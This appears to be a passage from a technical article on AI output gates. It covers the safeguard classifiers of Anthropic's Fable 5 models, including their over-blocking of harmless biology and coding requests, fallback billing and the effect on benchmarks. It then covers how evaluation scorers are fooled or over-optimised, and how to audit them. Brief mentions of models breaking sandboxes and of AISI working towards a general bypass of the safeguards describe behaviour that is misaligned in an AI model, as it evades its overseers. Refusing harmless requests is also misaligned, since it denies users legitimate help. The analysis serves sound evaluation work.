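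Anthropic reports that, in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. That figure covers only one technique, so it isn't the classifier's overall recall on dangerous requests. Anthropic also acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but its announcement doesn't quantify the increase.

Anthropic says that the behaviour in Amazon's report was a borderline case within the safety margin, and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the new classifier mainly blocks more low-risk requests from programmers.

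### Retraining on rewritten rules

The August update went the other way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised the classifier, which learns from data based on written rules:

1. Rewrite the rules to describe harmless uses of biology in detail.
2. Ask experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. Produce new training data from the rules and retrain the classifier.
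4. Check that it still generally blocks harmful requests and research that could serve either good or harmful ends.

In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, now Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

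Fewer fallbacks don't necessarily mean a lower error rate. Suppose the launch version blocked 1,000 biology requests, and a perfect classifier would have blocked only 50 of them (the numbers are invented). After an 85% cut, 150 blocks remain. If the new classifier still catches all 50, precision has risen from 5% to 33%, but two-thirds of its blocks are still mistakes. If it catches only 30, it lets 20 dangerous requests through. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the numbers needed to tell these cases apart.

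Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It widened the cybersecurity margin because the new model was better at hacking, but it reports fewer false rejections than Fable 5 had at launch. Part of that drop comes from a change in the rules, which now allow the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, rather than from a more accurate classifier.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, this release has 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. The biology figure is probably the August improvement reported again, because the system card describes Fable 5.1's biology safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of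 the interventions.

Fable 5.2 came out in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two topics made up nearly all the blocks, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's total to produce the overall 55% drop. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

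Together, the August and November cuts would leave about 9% of the original biology fallbacks ($0.15 \times 0.60$) if people asked similar questions in both tests. Mistakes still occur. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* mentions an independent evaluation in which a request for a plan to protect an application against attack triggered a switch to Opus 4.8.

### What users can choose

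In Anthropic's apps, switching is automatic unless the user turns it off. After a switch, a label shows which model answered, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes back. The flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger another block after the user changes back, so users can edit it first. If they turn automatic switching off, a block pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

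Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. Professionals can apply to verification programmes that give approved users fewer restrictions in cybersecurity or the life sciences.

Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up the fallback themselves. They can accept Anthropic's recommended fallback for each topic or name up to three models to try in order. Without a fallback, their program gets a refusal that counts as a successful response, so monitoring that checks only for errors won't detect it. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user still gets the refusal, so developers need enough capacity on both models.

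After a conversation falls back, the API usually sends its later requests straight to the same fallback model for about an hour. This avoids paying for attempts that the gate would probably block again. As a result, a harmless follow-up may go to Opus without Fable's classifiers checking it.

### Who pays for a blocked request

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that the gate blocked before any output, as Bricken, Murag and Grace explained in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026). By September, it was charging for such blocks when the topic was biology, frontier model development or extraction of the model's reasoning, but cybersecurity blocks were still free. If a block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and the text already written, whatever the topic. The Opus answer costs extra in every case.

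At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked biology request of 100,000 tokens would cost $1, plus the charge for Opus. A biologist therefore pays for both the blocked request and Opus's answer, even when the request was harmless.

Anthropic charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only where it believes mistakes are least common. Its help page refers to the lowest false positive *rates*, while its developer guide refers to low *volumes* of false positives, and neither gives a number. These measures are different, because a classifier could wrongly block half of all harmless biology questions and still produce a low volume of false positives if few people asked about biology.

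Users do get a refund for one cost of switching models. Models can keep a processed copy of a conversation, called a cache, but each model needs its own. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a credit that covers the extra cost of making a second copy. At launch, writing to a cache cost 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, and reading from it cost a tenth of that normal price. With the credit, moving a cached conversation of 100,000 tokens to Opus would cost the same as 10,000 input tokens at the normal price, instead of at least 125,000.

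### Counting fallback answers in benchmarks

The gate made Fable 5 hard to evaluate, because some of the answers under its name came from Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports how three evaluators dealt with this in June:

| Evaluator | How it counted fallbacks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis | One blended score | 64.9 on its index, with Opus answering about 8% of tasks |
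| Vals AI | Two scores, one with Opus's answers and one with refusals as failures | 93.2% and 55.6% on graduate-level science questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separate scores for tasks with and without a fallback, and one for all tasks | 17.6%, 22.8% and 22.0% |

The blended score is closest to what a user gets in Anthropic's apps with switching turned on. A score that counts refusals as failures suits a developer who hasn't set up a fallback. On the Vals AI science questions, counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. If both scores came from the same run, the gate must have blocked at least 38% of the questions, because Opus answered that many correctly. On the Vals AI overall index, where few tasks involved the blocked subjects, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

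Neither method isolates Fable 5's own ability. Agents' Last Exam came closer by comparing models only on the tasks that Fable 5 finished by itself. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%. These results don't cover the science tasks that the gate tended to remove, so they can't show how well Fable 5 would have done without the gate.

The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in this test. If 35% of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest had 22.8%, the overall rate would be about 21%, not 22%. The 35% may measure something slightly different, so it is best treated as approximate.

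Evaluators can avoid some of this trouble by recording which model gave each answer. The documentation for Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how to name a fallback model for a test and which fields record the topic of a refusal if no model answers.

### The missing error rates

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reports that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions overall. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be true, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what a biologist would have experienced. For example, if 45 of every 1,000 sessions involved those subjects and the gate blocked something in all of them, only 4.5% of sessions would contain a fallback.

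The Anthropic announcements and help pages described here don't give the gate's false rejection rate, precision or recall on real traffic. The percentages for August, September and November are Anthropic's own measurements of reductions from an unpublished starting point.

Anthropic does report some outside tests of whether the gate catches harmful requests. One unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. The launch announcement doesn't give the number of requests, and if there were only 30, the true miss rate on similar requests could still be about 10%. Anthropic also reports that in a brief test, AISI made progress towards a general way around the safeguards, so a perfect score on single messages doesn't rule out other failures.

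Outsiders can estimate the false rejection rate by submitting harmless questions and counting the notices. They can't use this method to measure how often dangerous requests get through in real traffic, because those requests produce no notice.

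## Finding what validation missed

A gate can reach 85% recall in its final test and do much worse a few months later. The test measures the share of bad outputs the scorer catches in one sample but doesn't identify the patterns the scorer relies on to catch them, and those patterns may not hold for later outputs.

| What goes wrong | Symptom | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scorer relies on a shortcut, such as how much a summary copies | It passes false summaries that copy and rejects good ones that paraphrase | Pairs of summaries that differ in one error |
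| The inputs or the summarising model change | Error rates differ between languages, topics or models | A labelled sample for each |
| Someone optimises outputs for the score | Scores rise, but people see no improvement | Human labels, or a scorer that played no part in the optimisation |

### Scorers that measure copying or length

A summary that copies whole sentences from an article is rarely false, so a scorer can look accurate just by detecting copying. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared two trained factual checkers, FactCC and DAE, with *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Density can't distinguish a true summary from a false one that copies as much. Yet on summaries from 16 systems, it predicted human ratings of faithfulness about as well as DAE and better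 than FactCC.

Both checkers' scores also had a higher correlation with density (0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE) than with the human ratings (0.36 and 0.38). This doesn't prove that they rely on copying, because copied summaries really are more faithful on average. Stronger evidence comes from systems that write faithful summaries in their own words, where copying is no guide. Durmus and colleagues checked how often each scorer put two systems in the same order as people did:

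| Scorer | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Systems of similar quality are harder to rank, but that alone would move a scorer's accuracy towards 50%, not below it. The researchers trained the checker in the last row with a second output for predicting density, and adjusted the network to make that prediction fail. A version of FactCC built on the same underlying model but without this step got only 28% of the paraphrasing pairs right.

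A scorer can also rely on length as a shortcut. On one set of conversations, a trained scorer for chat replies correlated more with the length of the reply (0.36) than with human ratings (0.32).

The summary service can look for such a shortcut in its labelled data. Suppose 70% of its good summaries copy heavily and 30% mostly paraphrase. If the gate rejects 2% of the copying summaries and 12% of the paraphrasing ones, its overall false rejection rate is still 5%. But that rate would rise to about 12% if the service switched to a model that always paraphrased.

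### Scorers that favour predictable text

A reference-free scorer assigns a number to a text given its source, just as a text-generating model assigns a probability to an output. Every such scorer rates some text highest, whether or not people would like that text. Deutsch and colleagues therefore claim that using such a scorer amounts to judging one generation model with another.

Deutsch and colleagues' clearest example is Prism-src, which scores a translation by the average log probability that its own translation model assigns to it. The German word "Kater" can mean a hangover or a tomcat. Prism-src gave −1.6 to a correct human translation about a hangover and −0.4, a better score, to "he has only one powerful cat". It scored all but one of the competing German-to-English systems above the human translations. COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings, showed less of this bias, perhaps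 because some of those ratings were of human translations. Deutsch and colleagues assumed that the human translations were better and didn't have people rate them again.

A service can test for this bias by mixing good human-written summaries into the gate's input. If the gate rejects them more often than equally good machine-written ones, it is partly measuring how machine-like a text is.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show how far predictability can diverge from quality. Generative perplexity is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average log probability of a text's tokens under a fixed language model, so lower is better. Researchers use it to rate diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Franca and Tong built four generators that needed no training. One simply cycles through the 400 most common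 tokens in a fixed order:

| Text | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | Variety of tokens (higher is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| The 400-token cycle | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |

The cycle is nonsense, but it has a better perplexity than Plaid, presumably because the scoring model can predict the tokens once the cycle repeats. Researchers often report the variety of tokens within each text to catch repetition, and the cycle passes that check too. MAUVE detects it, but MAUVE scores whole collections of texts, so a gate can't use it to judge a single output. The test set for a gate that uses likelihood should therefore include some nonsense.

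### Tests that differ in one error

To find out what a judge relies on, developers can hold everything fixed except the one fact that should decide the verdict. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, did this for answers that cite outdated technical standards. Each question asked which document specified some topic on a given date. For each of 48 replaced standards, they prepared four items:

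- an answer that wrongly cites the old standard after its replacement
- an answer that correctly cites the new standard
- the first answer again, with the question's date moved to before the replacement, so that it becomes correct
- an answer about another topic that correctly cites an old standard, which a newer document has updated but not replaced

A judge that objects to every old citation will catch the wrong answer but also reject the third item. In a pilot, this check showed that an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date. Shah and colleagues also counted a catch only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason, since a judge could flag a wrong answer for an unrelated reason.

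The judges could see the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some tests they also saw a line from a record of which standards were still in force. With a correct record, they caught nearly every outdated citation, but so would a program that simply looked up the answer. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as in force:

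| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A validation test with complete records would have missed this problem. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three judges, though the improvement was statistically clear only for Gemini and GPT-5.5. The warning also brought back false alarms on updated standards. The test covers one kind of error in one collection, but it suggests checking any gate whose judge sees another program's findings by deleting some of those findings and seeing whether the judge still catches the errors they described.

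The same design works for the summary service:

| Summary | Article | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The company lost $3 million" | The loss was $30 million | Reject |
| "The company lost $30 million" | The loss was $30 million | Pass |
| "The company lost $3 million" | The same article, edited to give a loss of $3 million | Pass |
| "The company lost about $30 million" | The loss was $29.6 million | Pass |

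A scorer that ignores the article must give the same verdict on the first and third rows. (The WMT25 baseline that never saw the source would fail here, despite its respectable agreement with people.)

The useful result is the share of pairs in which the gate rejects the false output and accepts its correct twin. If the gate rejects 90 of 100 false summaries but also 70 of their 100 correct twins, its recall is 90%, but it has judged at most 30 pairs correctly. Developers need pairs that aren't in the training data for this test.

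### New languages, topics and models

*BabelJudge* also uses pairs with a known answer. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged each one in five ways, such as cutting the end or changing a number, at two levels of severity. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then chose between the good and damaged versions in both orders:

| Language | Chose the good answer | Same verdict in both orders |
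| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% |

In Swahili, the judge changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs when the answers swapped places. Its position bias, meaning its overall preference for one position, was small in every language because the changes mostly cancelled out. An operator who measured only position bias would have missed the instability.

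Ten answers per language are too few for precise estimates, and the judge is old and small. The damage may also have been uneven across languages, because one method targets capitalised or name-like words, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters. The results are a reason to test each language, but they don't measure how current judges handle Swahili.

Many researchers skip that test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention judge models in a large archive of language research. Of these, 33 used the models as evaluators in multilingual settings or for languages with little data. The paper reports that researchers in these 33 studies tended to trust the judges too much and usually relied on a single one.

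For a gate that scores one summary at a time, the equivalent of swapping the order of two summaries is to score the same summary again after a harmless change, such as a different line break, and count how often the verdict changes.

Developers can estimate how well the classifier will handle a new topic by leaving a known one out of its training data. For example, they can train it on every topic except medicine and measure how far its recall on medical summaries drops. The drop is a rough forecast for the next unfamiliar topic. The same method works for unfamiliar failures. Suppose recall on lost qualifications is 85% when the training data includes them and 40% when it doesn't. The classifier will then probably miss more than half the cases of a new kind of failure that is about as subtle. Developers can still train the final classifier on all the data.

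When the summarising model is replaced, the operator should run the old and new models on the same 1,000 articles and compare their rejection rates, which takes no labels. If the rates differ, the new model may be better or worse, or the scorer may only be reacting to its style, so people need to label a sample. Similar rates don't prove that nothing has changed, because the new model may write more bad summaries while the scorer catches a smaller share of them.

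### Why chasing a score makes it less reliable

Choosing the output with the highest score favours good outputs, but it also favours outputs that the scorer overrates. Suppose 4% of the service's summaries are bad. The scorer correctly ranks three-quarters of these below every good summary, but it gives the rest, 1% of all summaries, its highest score. Here is what happens if the service writes several summaries of each article and delivers the one with the highest score:

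| Summaries written per article | Delivered summaries that are bad |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18% |

With two candidates, the scorer usually filters out the errors it can detect. If each candidate has a 1% chance of getting a high score it doesn't deserve, there is an 18% chance ($1 - 0.99^{20}$) that at least one in 20 will, and the service will always deliver that one. The average score of the delivered summaries keeps rising as the number of candidates grows.

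Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one large scorer in place of human judgement, trained smaller scorers on its ratings, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller scorers' ratings kept rising, while the large scorer's ratings rose at first and then fell.

Deutsch and colleagues found a similar gap with real scorers. They generated candidate translations from German to English and chose the ones that COMET-QE scored highest. These averaged 0.478 on COMET-QE, 38% above the best system in that year's competition. They also built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever article sentence most increased the score from QuestEval, a reference-free summary scorer. The optimised outputs were often average or worse on measures that use references. The evidence comes from these other automatic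 measures because having people rate everything again would have cost too much.

For generative perplexity, Franca and Tong can work out where optimisation leads. If $G$ is the generator's distribution over texts and $R$ is the scoring model's, the logarithm of the score is proportional to

$$H(G) + D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, R).$$

$H(G)$ measures how varied the generator's texts are, and the second term measures how far their distribution is from the scoring model's. A lower total is better, so a generator can improve its score by producing less varied texts. The best possible score goes to a generator that always writes the one text to which $R$ assigns the highest probability, and even a perfect copy of $R$ scores worse.

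Training a model on the scorer's ratings optimises for those ratings much more strongly than choosing between two retries does. The WMT25 organisers saw signs of this in translation systems tuned on COMET-22. Developers can also optimise for the scorer by accident. If they keep adjusting the summariser's prompt until the gate rejects fewer summaries, they may be removing errors, or only wording them in ways the gate misses. Somebody has to check the accepted summaries to tell which.

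### Auditing delivered outputs

Reviewing rejected summaries measures the gate's precision but not its recall, because the bad summaries it missed aren't among them. If 340 of the day's 820 rejections are bad, recall could be 85% (with 60 bad summaries missed) or 36% (with 600 missed). Readers' complaints help to find misses but can't be used to count them, because readers who haven't seen the article rarely notice a wrong figure.

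An audit therefore needs a random sample of deliveries as well as rejections:

1. A program draws both samples at known rates and mixes them, so that the labellers can't tell what the gate decided.
2. People label each summary using the same definition as in the original validation, and record the topic, the model and the kind of failure.
3. The operator scales up the counts from each pile to estimate misses, false rejections and recall.
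4. Someone reads every miss and writes a matched pair for each suspected cause. If the gate passes the false version and its correct twin in most new pairs of that kind, it has a blind spot.
5. The misses join the training data, and the next audit uses new summaries.

The deliveries don't all need the same sampling rate. In the running example, 1,480 of the 9,180 delivered summaries came fairly close to rejection, and 40 of them were bad. The other 7,700 looked safer and included 20 bad ones. If people label 380 from the first group and 620 from the second, they will find about 12 misses, compared with six or seven in 1,000 deliveries chosen at random. If the operator scales up each group's count of misses separately, the typical error in the estimated daily total also falls from about 22 misses to about 18.

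Summaries with errors the scorer can't detect will often be among those it rates safest, so it would be a mistake to sample only the ones that came close to rejection.

Audits also have to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose people check 200 random deliveries a day, which takes about ten hours. At the usual miss rate of 0.65%, they will find about nine bad summaries a week. If the operator investigates whenever they find 15 or more in a week, false alarms will occur about once every 21 weeks. If the miss rate doubles, the first week's count will have about an 81% chance of reaching 15.

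### Estimating bad outputs from the rejection rate

The service already has its rejection rate every day without labelling anything. If $b$ is the share of all summaries that are bad, $r$ the gate's recall and $f$ its false rejection rate, then the rejection rate is

$$q = rb + f(1-b).$$

Solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{q - f}{r - f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* mentions recent work that applies it to judge models. With 85% recall and 5% false rejections, a rejection rate of 8.2% implies that $0.032/0.80 = 4\%$ of summaries are bad. If the rejection rate rises to 10%, the implied share is $0.05/0.80 = 6.25\%$. The share of bad summaries has then risen by 56%, although the rejection rate has risen by only 22%, because about half of the rejections are good summaries rejected by mistake,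 and the number of those barely changes.

The result is sensitive to the false rejection rate, for which a validation sample of 1,000 gave an interval of 3.8% to 6.6%. With a rejection rate of 10%, the corrected share of bad summaries could be anywhere from 4.3% to 7.6%, even if recall is exactly 85%. If the rejection rate falls below 5%, the formula gives a negative share, so either the assumed 5% is wrong or the day's count was low by chance.

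The correction also assumes that recall and the false rejection rate haven't changed since validation:

| What happens | Rejection rate | Share bad by the formula | True share bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 8.2% | 4% | 4% |
| More summaries are bad | 10% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| False rejections rise to 6.9% | 10% | 6.25% | 4% |
| Bad summaries double and recall falls to 50% | 8.6% | 4.5% | 8% |

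The last row is the most dangerous, because the rejection rate barely moves while the number of misses rises from 60 to 400 a day. An audit would find this quickly, because about 4.4% of deliveries would be bad and a single day's sample of 200 should contain about nine of them. The rejection rate is a useful daily warning sign, but it can't replace the audit.

### Combining machine scores with human labels

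Prediction-powered inference uses a scorer to get a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels. Let $z$ be 1 if a person calls a summary bad and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be the scorer's probability that it is bad. With $L$ labelled summaries and $U$ unlabelled ones, the estimate of the share that are bad is

$$\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (z - \lambda g).$$

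The number $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate uses the scorer, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary average of the human labels. Suppose people label 1,000 deliveries and find nine bad ones, or 0.9%. The scorer's average probability is 0.6% on those summaries and 0.5% on the 8,180 that nobody labelled. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is

$$0.5\% + (0.9\% - 0.6\%) = 0.8\%.$$

The scorer rated the labelled sample slightly riskier than the rest, so the estimate comes down a little. If the scorer's probabilities are all too high or too low, the error appears in both scorer averages and cancels out. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is therefore correct on average even with a biased scorer, as long as the labelled summaries are a random sample.

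With the best choice of $\lambda$ and many more unlabelled summaries than labelled ones, the share of labels saved is about the square of the correlation between $g$ and $z$, so a correlation of 0.4 saves about 16%. A negative correlation also saves some labels, because $\lambda$ can be negative.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* applied the method to comparing translation systems, so there $z$ and $g$ are the differences between two systems' scores on the same text. It calculated the average saving for each automatic scorer on six datasets:

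| Dataset | Best scorer of any kind | Best scorer without a reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to German, 2022 | 15.5% | 10.1% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 7.0% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 6.9% |

A saving of 9% to 19% is worth having, but people still have to do most of the labeling. Using the scorer alone would be far cheaper but much less reliable. 95% confidence intervals calculated from one judge's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the same judge's scores with human labels contained it close to 95% of the time, and were narrower than those from human labels alone. The scorers in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may save more.

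If the summary service's scorer can only sort summaries into the four risk groups used to set the threshold, it would save up to 46% of the labels needed to estimate the share of all summaries that are bad. It would save only about 1% of the labels needed to estimate the share of *delivered* summaries that are bad, because the gate has already removed most of the summaries that the scorer can identify as bad. A second scorer that misses different errors could save more.

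The method also needs a reasonable number of labels. In simulations with only 20 labelled texts, a standard test found a false difference up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A test that repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores at random was more reliable with samples that small.
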